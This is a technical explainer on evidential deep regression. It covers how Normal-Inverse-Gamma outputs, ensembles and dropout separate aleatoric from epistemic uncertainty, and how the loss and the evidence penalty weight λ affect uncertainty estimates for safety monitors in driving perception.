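# Evidential regression for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in safety monitors for neural networks

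## Two kinds of uncertainty and what a safety monitor needs to know

Evidential regression trains a neural network to predict a number, such as a distance or a price, and to produce two measures of the prediction's uncertainty in the same calculation. One measure describes how noisy the data are, and the other describes how little the network has learned about inputs like the current one. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights to lower a penalty, called the loss, over a collection of examples. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard form of the method in *Deep Evidential Regression*, motivated by the growing use of neural networks in safety-critical work.

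A safety monitor watches a neural network while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when the output looks unreliable. Builders of these monitors are interested in the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge. An estimate that took little compute and rose whenever the input was unfamiliar would suit them well. Researchers disagree about whether evidential regression provides such an estimate. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that evidential methods do not represent missing knowledge faithfully.

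### Fog and a crane

In this example, a car has one forward-facing camera and a network that estimates, from each image, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. Its engineers trained the network on road images, each paired with a distance measured by a laser scanner. Two new images are hard for the network.

One image shows a car ahead in fog, a common kind of scene in the training set. In training images that looked just like it, the true distance ranged from about 34 to 46 metres, so the best available estimate is about 40 metres, give or take 6. The other image is perfectly clear, and the obstacle is a mobile crane, a type of vehicle that never appeared in training. A network trained on a few hundred cranes might well estimate its distance to within a metre, but this network's estimate could be nearly right or wrong by half the distance.

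The uncertainty in the fog image is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. More data could remove the uncertainty about the crane, which is epistemic because it comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Jürgens and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of p(y | x), the true distribution of the distance y for an image x. They describe epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of how close the network's estimate of that distribution is to the true one.

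A monitor has more reason to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart when the system can refuse or delay a decision. If the car had to commit to one number and act on it, the distinction might not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way. In fog, the "give or take 6" is based on many foggy examples, so the car can plan with it by slowing down and keeping a larger margin. With the crane, the error bar is as untested as the prediction, so the car can't use it to compute a margin. It makes more sense there to hand over control or fall back on another sensor, and to save the image for the next round of training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) suggest much the same in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, where a post office that sorts letters by zip code passes the uncertain ones to a person.

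Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, open with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argue that a high uncertainty estimate would probably have averted the crash. This is true only if the estimate would have been high for that image, which is difficult to achieve. Safety standards offered little help with this, at least a few years ago. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the system, set no strict criteria for uncertainty or for inputs unlike the training data.

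Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on which inputs are available. If the car gets a radar that sees through fog, most of the "irreducible" scatter in the fog image disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes that separate cleanly once the learner gets a second feature. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) goes further, arguing that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The choice of model also matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the model's family of functions contains a good enough answer and doubt about whether training has found the best member of that family. More crane images help training find the best member, but they do little if the family is too simple.

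### The mean-and-variance network

Ordinary regression minimises the squared error, which teaches a network the average distance for a given image and nothing about the scatter around it. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output for the scatter. They treated each target y as a draw from a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, whose mean μ and variance σ² are both outputs of the network and both depend on the input. The distribution from which one assumes the target to come is the likelihood. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this Gaussian assigns to the observed target:

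L = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The error term, (y − μ)² / (2σ²), increases with the squared error and decreases as the predicted variance grows. On its own, it would let the network reduce the loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The logarithm term prevents this because it grows with σ². Suppose the prediction is off by 6 metres. The loss is about 6.1 with σ = 2, 3.2 with σ = 6, and 4.0 with σ = 20. It is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so over many similar images σ² settles at their average squared error, without anyone having to label the noise.

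Dividing by σ² also gives examples with high predicted variance less influence on the weights, an effect Kendall and Gal call learned attenuation. This helps when the examples really are noisy, but Nix and Weigend found that it can also hinder learning. Early in training, errors are large wherever the network has not yet learned the mean, so the variance output marks those regions as noisy and the network learns little more there. They therefore trained in three phases, fitting the mean alone, then the variance with the mean frozen, then both together.

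The method worked nearly perfectly on artificial data with known Gaussian noise. Of 100,000 errors on new data, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. In a second experiment, on measurements of a laser's intensity, the only noise was rounding error of at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 6.92. Nix and Weigend explain that everything above 0.50 came from the model's own misfit. A variance output trained this way measures the errors that remain at the training points, whatever their cause, so it does not isolate aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal saw a related effect in image networks. When they modelled only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensated for the missing one.

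The design is still in use. *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026) combines four such networks. In computational physics, *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models* (2026) compares one with an evidential model.

For the crane, though, the variance output is no use, because the loss does not constrain it. The loss is a sum over training examples. *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling* (2025) shows that with unlimited data this sum becomes an average over all inputs and targets, each weighted by its probability density p(y, x). Crane images have zero density in the training distribution, so changing only their σ from 1 metre to 100 leaves the loss the same. The network will still output some σ for a crane, but weights fitted to cars and lorries determine it,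 and it may be small or large. Amini and colleagues call a model trained with this loss "oblivious" to its epistemic uncertainty.

Kendall and Gal trained a depth-estimation network on Make3D, a set of laser-scanned scenes, and then tested it on indoor photographs from a different dataset, NYUv2. The mean aleatoric variance did not rise on the new dataset; it was 0.485 on Make3D's own test images and 0.461 on NYUv2.

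### Ensembles, dropout and their cost

One way to expose missing knowledge is to train several networks and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five mean-and-variance networks. All five train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples. On familiar inputs the data hold them to nearly the same answer. Elsewhere nothing does, and they tend to drift apart. The combined prediction is the average of the five means, and the combined variance is the average of the five σ² plus the variance of the five means around their average. Invented figures for the two images show how the parts separate:

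| | Five predicted distances (m) | Average σ² | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 | 36 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| Crane | 18, 24, 27, 31, 40 | 1 | 54 | 55 |

The totals are of the same order, so a monitor that read only the total would treat the images much alike. The disagreement column separates them. In a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the ensemble improved on a single network most clearly far from the data. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of epistemic uncertainty, however, because networks can agree for bad reasons. When they trained an ensemble of classifiers on handwritten digits and showed it letters, agreement was highest for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

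Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from one network. During training, dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step to keep it from fitting its examples too closely. Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on after training, run the same image through the network many times with a different random subset off each time, and take the variance of the outputs as the epistemic estimate. They show that dropout approximates a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given the data instead of settling on one. The error bars of such a method should be narrower where data are plentiful. In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues found that the part of the variance due to uncertain weights can shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the density of the data, though they worked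 with models much simpler than a deep network.

Kendall and Gal combined dropout sampling with a variance output, and their estimates changed in the right directions. As the training set grew from a quarter of Make3D to half and then all of it, the mean epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When the network trained on all of Make3D was tested on indoor photographs, its mean epistemic variance rose to 4.87. These are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show how often a single strange image would stand out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also cautions that both estimates only approximate the true uncertainties, and that how closely they do so needs testing.

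Running a network repeatedly to estimate epistemic uncertainty takes time and memory. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, and drawing 50 dropout samples often made it 50 times slower. At 7.5 seconds per image, a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres before the estimate is ready. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, but Kendall and Gal ran into their graphics processor's memory limits with large image networks. An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters to store. Kendall and Gal closed by naming real-time epistemic uncertainty as an open problem. Evidential regression is one answer, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over μ and σ² themselves in one pass. On a small housing-price benchmark, Amini and colleagues timed their method at 0.85 milliseconds, against 3.24 for dropout and 3.35 for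 an ensemble, each using five samples run in parallel.

### How to test an uncertainty figure

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The crane is unfamiliar, but the fog is familiar even when visibility is poor. A clear photograph of a snow-covered street would also be unfamiliar to a network trained only on summer roads.

The usual measure of how well a score picks out unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,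 so multiplying them all by a thousand would leave it unchanged. This is why Jürgens and colleagues say that tasks like this one need only a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that an epistemic variance of 4 square metres corresponds to errors of about 2 metres.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If the distance network gives a 90% interval for each of 1,000 images, about 900 of the intervals should contain the true distance. Error bars of two standard deviations should cover 95.4% of Gaussian errors. In Nix and Weigend's laser experiment, they covered 94.9% on the training data but 88.0% on new points from the same laser.

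Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rightly test calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs separately. Calibration is an average over the images in the test set. If none of the 1,000 shows a crane, two networks that agree on all of them get identical calibration scores, even if one gives a crane an interval of 50 metres and the other an interval of 50 centimetres. Adding a few cranes barely helps. With ten among the 1,000, a network's intervals could miss all ten, cover 900 of the other 990, and still have exactly 90% coverage. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the general problem as the gap between marginal coverage, which averages over inputs, and conditional coverage, which has to hold at (almost) every input. A monitor needs something close to conditional coverage at the inputs its designers never collected, and no score computed on familiar data can establish that.

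## A distribution over the mean and the variance

Evidential regression grew out of work on classification, where a network chooses from a fixed list of categories instead of predicting a number. A standard classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Those probabilities can't distinguish randomness from missing knowledge, because a coin flip and a yes-or-no question about an unknown Swahili word both come out as 50–50. Two methods from 2018 addressed this by having the network output a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities.

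### Distributions over class probabilities

Both methods use the Dirichlet distribution. For K classes it has K positive parameters, a₁ to a_K, whose sum is S. Its average probability for class k is a_k/S, and a larger S concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average of 0.5. Under (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the standard deviation is 0.29, while under (50, 50) the standard deviation is 0.05. The flat distribution suits the Swahili word, and the narrow one suits a coin after many tosses.

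Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a network to output a non-negative number, called evidence, for each class. They set each class's Dirichlet parameter, a_k, to its evidence plus one, and measure uncertainty as K/S, the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters. In their example with ten classes, zero evidence makes all ten parameters equal to one, so the distribution is flat and the uncertainty is 10/10 = 1. If the network outputs evidence of 40 for the first class and none for the others, S is 50, the uncertainty falls to 0.2, and the average probability of the first class is 41/50, or 0.82.

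The change to the network is small. Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with one that sets negative outputs to zero. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) instead uses the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), which is smooth and turns any number z into a positive one.

The network is meant to learn which patterns support which class, so that a large circular stroke, for example, adds evidence for the digit zero. Sensoy and colleagues tested this by slowly rotating an image of the digit 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, assigning high probability to both wrong answers. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

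In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) describe the distribution's intended shape more explicitly. It should be narrow and close to certainty in one class for a clear, familiar image, narrow and centred on even odds for a familiar but ambiguous image, and flat for an unfamiliar image. They trained the network directly towards these shapes, with a narrow Dirichlet as the target for familiar examples and a flat one for unfamiliar examples. The network therefore needs unfamiliar examples during training, and its designers choose how narrow the familiar target is. Malinin and Gales explain that the usual classification loss can't set S by itself, because the loss depends only on the average probabilities, and multiplying every parameter by the same constant changes S but not those averages.

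For the car, this would mean collecting images to represent everything it has not yet encountered. Amini and colleagues point out that choosing such a collection is difficult in most applications, and designed their regression method to train only on familiar data.

### The Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution

The mean-and-variance network outputs one μ and one σ² for each image. Amini and colleagues keep its Gaussian likelihood but treat μ and σ² as unknown, so their network outputs a distribution over pairs of values (μ, σ²). They use the Normal-Inverse-Gamma (NIG) distribution, which has four parameters, γ, ν, α and β. It is easiest to understand as a recipe for generating a distance:

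1. Draw the noise variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β.
2. Draw the mean μ from a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν.
3. Draw the distance y from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

The first two steps make up the NIG distribution, and the third is the likelihood. The inverse-gamma distribution covers positive numbers only, as a variance requires. Its density is

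p(σ²) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−β/σ²)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. The exponential makes variances much smaller than β very unlikely, and the power of 1/σ² makes large ones unlikely. Multiplying this density by the Gaussian density for μ gives the density of the pair:

p(μ, σ²) = (β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2πσ²))) · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−(2β + ν(γ − μ)²) / (2σ²))

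The parameter γ is the centre of the distribution of μ and is used as the predicted distance. β sets the scale of the noise variance σ² and, like σ², is measured in square metres. α controls how precisely the distribution fixes σ². With α = 3 and β = 2, for example, σ² has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the noise variance could easily be half or double its mean. With α = 30 and β = 29, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.19. ν controls how closely μ stays to γ relative to the noise. At ν = 100, μ varies around γ with a standard deviation one tenth as large as σ.

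Amini and colleagues describe the distribution as a product of one distribution for μ and one for σ². This is imprecise because the variance of μ depends on σ², so a draw with more noise also has a less certain mean.

Networks with these four outputs already existed. In *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks* (2018), Gurevich and Stuke used the same distribution, written in terms of 1/σ² instead of σ², with separate weights for each parameter. They concluded that their method estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Amini and colleagues also interpreted the spread of μ as epistemic uncertainty and added an evidence penalty to the loss.

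### From four outputs to two variances

To convert an ordinary regression network, one replaces its single output with four and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The first output is γ, which can take any value. The other three, for ν, α and β, pass through softplus to make them positive. The network then adds 1 to α because the average noise variance is finite only when α is greater than 1. If the raw outputs are 10, 3.98, 1.85 and 1.85, then γ = 10, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2.

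The extra outputs add very few parameters. Amini and colleagues trained a network that estimates the depth at every pixel of an indoor photograph. The ordinary version had 7,846,657 parameters, and the evidential version had 119 more.

The prediction and the two variances follow from the recipe. Whatever value σ² takes, μ has an average of γ, so the prediction is E[μ] = γ. The aleatoric variance is the average of σ². To find it, one multiplies the inverse-gamma density by σ² and integrates. The extra σ² lowers the power of 1/σ² by one, which leaves an inverse-gamma shape with α − 1 in place of α. The integral of that shape is known, and the result is

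E[σ²] = β · Γ(α − 1)/Γ(α) = β/(α − 1)

The epistemic variance is the variance of μ. For a given σ² it equals σ²/ν, and since the centre γ does not depend on σ², one only has to average this over σ²:

Var[μ] = E[σ²]/ν = β/(ν(α − 1))

This resembles the elementary statistical rule that the average of n measurements with noise variance σ² has variance σ²/n. Here ν takes the place of n.

The epistemic variance is therefore always the aleatoric variance divided by ν. If the fog thickens and ν stays the same, both variances rise. In the earlier ensemble example, the fog image had an average noise variance of 36 and a disagreement of 0.4, and the crane had 1 and 54. To separate the two variances in the same way, an evidential network would need ν = 90 for the fog and about 0.02 for the crane. Both values are possible, since ν can be any positive number, but training has to produce them.

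The network's forecast for the distance itself is the predictive distribution, which takes both kinds of uncertainty into account. For a fixed σ², y is Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²(1 + 1/ν), because the doubt about μ adds to the noise. Averaging over σ² mixes Gaussians of different widths, and the integral again has the inverse-gamma form. The density is proportional to

(β + ν(y − γ)² / (2(1 + ν)))^−(α + ½)

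The predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has centre γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να), and 2α degrees of freedom. The tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. β and ν enter only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so different values of β and ν can give the same predictive distribution, which later causes problems in training.

For the network with γ = 10 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2, the formulas give:

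- an aleatoric variance of 2/(3 − 1) = 1 square metre
- an epistemic variance of 1/4 = 0.25 square metres
- a total of 1.25 square metres

The Student-t distribution gives the same total. Its squared scale is 2 × 5/(4 × 3) = 0.833, and with 6 degrees of freedom the variance is 6/4 times that, or 1.25. It differs from a Gaussian of the same variance mostly in the tails. Both give a 95% interval of about 10 ± 2.2 metres, but the 99.9% interval is ± 3.7 metres for the Gaussian and ± 5.4 metres for the Student-t. A car that keeps a margin against rare errors would therefore need a larger margin under the Student-t.

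### In what sense the distribution is a prior

Amini and colleagues call the NIG distribution an "evidential prior". In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what one believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and a posterior describes what one believes afterwards. The NIG distribution is a common prior for a Gaussian because it is conjugate, meaning that the posterior is also a NIG distribution. After n observations with average ȳ, the parameters become:

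- ν′ = ν + n
- α′ = α + n/2
- γ′ = (νγ + nȳ)/(ν + n)
- β′ = β + ½ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + ½ (nν/(ν + n)) (ȳ − γ)²

The new centre is a weighted average of the old centre and the mean of the data. The new β is the old β plus one term for the scatter within the data and another for how far the mean of the data lies from the old centre.

Suppose the car is parked in front of one obstacle, and the engineers start with the prior from the example. They take six readings with a noisy rangefinder and get 10, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 12 metres. The average is 11 and the squared deviations add up to 6, so β becomes 2 + 3 + 1.2 = 6.2. The last row of the table shows the result after 96 readings split evenly between 10 and 12 metres.

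| Readings | γ | ν | α | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 | 1.24 | 0.12 |
| 96 | 10.96 | 100 | 51 | 51.92 | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The aleatoric variance stays near 1, the actual scatter of the readings, while the epistemic variance falls as readings accumulate. This behaviour is desirable in a safety monitor, and it is guaranteed here because n appears in the formulas.

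In evidential regression, the network computes ν and α from the image instead of carrying out this update. It uses weights that training has adjusted to make the observed distances more probable, and it does not count observations. Most images occur only once in the training set, so any support from similar images has to come through the weights. If the engineers measured every scene 100 times instead of 10, with the same spread, the Bayesian update would raise ν by 100 instead of 10. The loss would hardly change for any given outputs, because it is an average over training examples.

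Gurevich and Stuke examined a training procedure that looks much closer to Bayesian updating. For each example, they calculated the posterior that the update rule would give and then adjusted the weights to bring the network's distribution closer to it. They proved that repeating this step does not make the distribution over the mean and variance converge to the true Bayesian posterior. The procedure is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the observed targets under the Student-t distribution, and the predictive distribution does converge to the true Gaussian. The forecast for y can therefore become correct without the epistemic variance having its Bayesian meaning.

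Papers differ on whether to call the network's output a prior or a posterior. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on earth science applications, calls it a "higher-order posterior distribution". Amini and colleagues use both words, since they set out to estimate a posterior and then place a prior on the likelihood. The main part of the training is well described as type II maximum likelihood, the statistical term for choosing a prior's parameters to fit the data. A prior chosen this way does not represent a belief held before seeing the data. The term "second-order distribution" avoids the confusion because it applies however the distribution was obtained.

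The Bayesian methods that dropout sampling approximates, by contrast, have a prior in the ordinary sense. Their designers choose a distribution over the weights before training, and the data update it to a posterior. The amount of data matters because each example rules out some weights. Jürgens and colleagues explain that evidential methods avoid the difficult calculation of that posterior by placing the distribution over the parameters of the likelihood instead. Each weight is then a single number, so the method doesn't directly represent uncertainty about the weights.

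Malinin and Gales make this omission explicit. Their full formula has three layers, which cover noise in the labels, mismatch between a new input and the training data, and doubt about the weights. They call the middle layer distributional uncertainty, which Bayesian methods usually treat as part of epistemic uncertainty. They replace the third layer with a single estimate of the weights to keep the calculation manageable. They assume this is sufficient with enough training data and suitable regularisation, so it may not be sufficient for a network trained on few examples.

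### Imagined observations

Under the update rule, n observations add n to ν and n to 2α, so a NIG distribution carries as much information as ν imagined observations of the mean and 2α of the variance. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) derives these counts from the update. In the example, ν = 4 and α = 3 correspond to four imagined observations of the mean and six of the variance. The ν of 0.02 that the crane would need corresponds to a fiftieth of an observation of the mean.

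This interpretation has led to a dispute over how to add up the counts. Amini and colleagues define the total evidence as 2ν + α, while Meinert and Lavin argue for ν + 2α, which follows directly from the update rule. For ν = 4 and α = 3 the totals are close, at 11 and 10, but they differ more when ν is very large or very small. With α still at 3, the fog image's ν of 90 gives totals of 183 and 96, and the crane's ν of 0.02 gives about 3 and 6. The fog image therefore has 60 times as much evidence as the crane under the first definition, but only 16 times as much under the second.

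The total appears only in the evidence penalty, so the choice of formula affects training but not the formulas for the two variances. In a reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues noted that averaging the counts instead of summing them would change nothing, because the penalty's weight λ could absorb the constant factor. That is correct, but no constant factor turns 2ν + α into ν + 2α. If the total is meant to count observations, the derivation supports Meinert and Lavin's formula. As a penalty, either formula discourages large values of ν and α, and experiments would have to show which works better.

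The values a trained network outputs also don't fit well with a literal count of observations. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) generated 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ between x = −4 and x = 4, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3, and trained 50 networks from different starting weights. α settled near 2 across the whole interval, which is equivalent to about four observations of the variance. If α counted observations, we would expect it to be large where data were plentiful and the fit was good.

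Jürgens and colleagues raise a different objection, that it is unnatural to estimate epistemic uncertainty from ν alone when both counts describe the spread of the distribution. The formula β/(ν(α − 1)) does include α, but only as part of the average noise variance. The two earlier settings, α = 3 with β = 2 and α = 30 with β = 29, both have an average noise variance of 1, so with ν = 4 both have an epistemic variance of 0.25, even though the first leaves the noise level very uncertain and the second nearly fixes it. Uncertainty about the noise level is also epistemic, but Var[μ] leaves it out. Jürgens and colleagues describe alternatives that take the whole distribution into account, such as its entropy, a general measure of spread.

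### Several targets and other likelihoods

A car may need an obstacle's position in two coordinates, and the errors in those coordinates can be related. For example, a network that places the obstacle too far ahead may also place it too far to the left. Two separate NIG distributions can't describe this relation. Meinert and Lavin therefore use the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, which replaces μ with a list of means and σ² with a covariance matrix. This matrix contains the variances and describes how the errors vary together. With one target, the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution reduces to the NIG distribution.

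Their version needs six outputs for two targets and ten for three, while separate NIG heads need eight and twelve. Part of the reduction comes from fixing the ratio between the two counts of imagined observations, so that the network outputs only one of them. Meinert and Lavin think it unnatural for the ratio to vary widely from input to input, and fixing it also removes the ambiguity between β and ν. However, it makes the overall scale of the two uncertainties arbitrary, so users who need that scale have to rescale the estimates.

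One test of the method used 300 points scattered around a circle, with the data thinnest on one side. Across 100 trained networks, the imagined count of observations tended to be lower where the data were thinnest, as it should be, but some networks did not show this pattern. Training on a smaller sample led to serious overfitting.

The same construction works for other kinds of data. Jürgens and colleagues list the usual pairs of likelihoods and conjugate distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over the probability of "yes". For counts, such as the number of pedestrians at a crossing, it outputs the parameters of a gamma distribution over the average rate.

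Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Mixture based Evidential Learning for Stereo Matching*, replace the single Gaussian with a weighted mixture of several, each with its own NIG distribution. Stereo matching estimates depth by comparing images from two cameras, and Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that pixels in these images often form clusters that a single Gaussian describes poorly. The predictive distribution becomes a mixture of Student-t distributions that all share the same centre γ, so it can change the shape of the tails but can't represent a pixel that could belong either to a car at 10 metres or to a wall at 40. On nine standard regression datasets, the mixture had a lower average prediction error than the single-Gaussian method on four, a higher one on three and the same on two, and most of the differences were small.

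The inverse-gamma distribution is one possible choice for the noise variance, and its main advantage is that the integrals have exact solutions. Amini and colleagues suggest testing alternatives, such as the log-normal or the heavier-tailed log-Cauchy distribution, to see how much the choice affects the estimates.

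## The loss function and what it trades off

An evidential network has to learn four outputs from a single observed distance per image. Amini and colleagues train it with a two-term loss. The first term measures how well the predictive distribution fits the observed distance, and the second penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong.

### The likelihood term and the evidence penalty

The likelihood term is the negative logarithm of the density that the Student-t predictive distribution assigns to the observed distance y:

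L_NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν). The error y − γ appears only inside a logarithm, so a very large error raises this loss much less than it would raise the Gaussian loss of the mean-and-variance network. When the error is small, a narrow distribution gives a lower loss than a wide one.

The evidence penalty multiplies the size of the error by the total evidence, and the full loss adds the two terms:

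L = L_NLL + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

The designers choose the weight λ before training. For the network with ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2, the total evidence is 11. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for an error of 2 metres is 0.01 × 2 × 11 = 0.22, and the penalty for an error of 0.1 metres is 0.011.

| Error (m) | Likelihood term | Evidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.1 |

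A Gaussian with the same variance would give a loss of about 41 for the 10-metre error.

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each output changes. *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-task Learning* (Oh and Shin, 2021) derives these gradients and shows that, as ν rises, the likelihood term falls if the squared error is below a limit of β(ν + 1)/(αν) and rises if it is above. In the example, the limit is 0.83 square metres, or an error of 0.91 metres. The corresponding limit for α is an error of 0.99 metres. The next table gives the gradients on either side of these limits. Training lowers an output when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative.

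| Error (m) | ν, likelihood term | ν, penalty | α, likelihood term | α, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.025 | +0.002 | −0.178 | +0.001 |
| 2 | +0.053 | +0.040 | +0.407 | +0.020 |

For the small error, the likelihood term increases the evidence and the penalty barely offsets this. For the large error, both terms reduce the evidence. The penalty nearly doubles the downward pressure on ν but adds only about 5% to the pressure on α, so in this example it reduces the evidence mainly by lowering ν.

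The epistemic and aleatoric variances differ only by the factor ν. When an error is large, training can reduce the likelihood loss by lowering ν or raising β, since either change widens the predictive distribution. Different combinations of β and ν can give the same predictive distribution, so only the penalty favours one combination over another.

### Why the classification penalty does not carry over

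In classification, Sensoy and colleagues discouraged false evidence with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their method removes the evidence for the correct class, then penalises the divergence between the remaining Dirichlet distribution and a flat one, which has no evidence for any class.

The natural counterpart in regression would be the divergence from a NIG distribution with zero evidence, where ν and α are both zero. Amini and colleagues point out that this divergence is undefined. It requires either Γ(0), which has no finite value, or division by zero, depending on which distribution comes first in the formula.

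Continuous labels also make it harder to isolate wrong evidence. In classification, wrong evidence is the evidence for any class other than the labeled one, but a measured distance is a point on a continuous line, so there is no list of wrong distances from which to remove evidence.

Amini and colleagues also tried a distribution with almost no evidence, setting ν = ε and α = 1 + ε for a small constant ε. The divergence is then finite, but it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The results depended so strongly on ε, and differed so much between datasets, that no value of λ had the desired effect. The formula for this divergence in their supplement omits the term ½ log(ν/ε). Without it, the divergence falls as ν rises, which would reward evidence for the mean. If the experiments used the printed formula, they provide little evidence of how the correct penalty would have performed.

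Multiplying the evidence by the error avoids these problems. It needs no reference distribution and barely penalizes high evidence when the prediction is accurate.

### Choosing λ

Amini and colleagues used the noisy curve y = x³ (which Meinert and colleagues later used too) to test the effect of λ. They trained on x from −4 to 4 and plotted the results from −6 to 6. The network has to extrapolate a long way outside the training range, since the curve rises from 64 at x = 4 to 216 at x = 6.

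As λ decreased, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero, so the network appeared confident where it had no data. As λ increased, this uncertainty grew, while the aleatoric uncertainty stayed the same. Amini and colleagues considered λ = 0.01 a good choice for this problem and used 0.1 for depth images. The epistemic variance of an unfamiliar input therefore depends partly on the designers' choice of λ. With the same training data and image, a variance of 4 square metres at one setting might have been 1 or 20 at another.

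Good values of λ also differ widely between tasks. Oh and Shin used 0.01 for an artificial curve and 0.0001 for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Units explain some of this variation. If the car's engineers switch from metres to centimetres, the likelihood term changes only by a constant, but every error in the penalty becomes 100 times larger. They would have to reduce λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep training the same. A published value of λ is hard to reuse without knowing the scale of the targets. Dividing the error in the penalty by the predicted noise would remove the units.

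In the cubic experiment, anyone could judge λ by looking at the curve beyond x = 4. The car's engineers can't make the same check, because they have no pictures of the vehicles they failed to anticipate. They could instead choose λ by its performance on familiar data held back from training. On a set of standard regression problems, Oh and Shin trained on 80% of the available training data and used the other 20% to compare 30 combinations of settings, chosen by an automated search. This method can rule out values of λ that harm the predictions, but it can't choose between two values that perform equally well on familiar data and produce very different uncertainty elsewhere. The cubic experiment suggests that such pairs are common.

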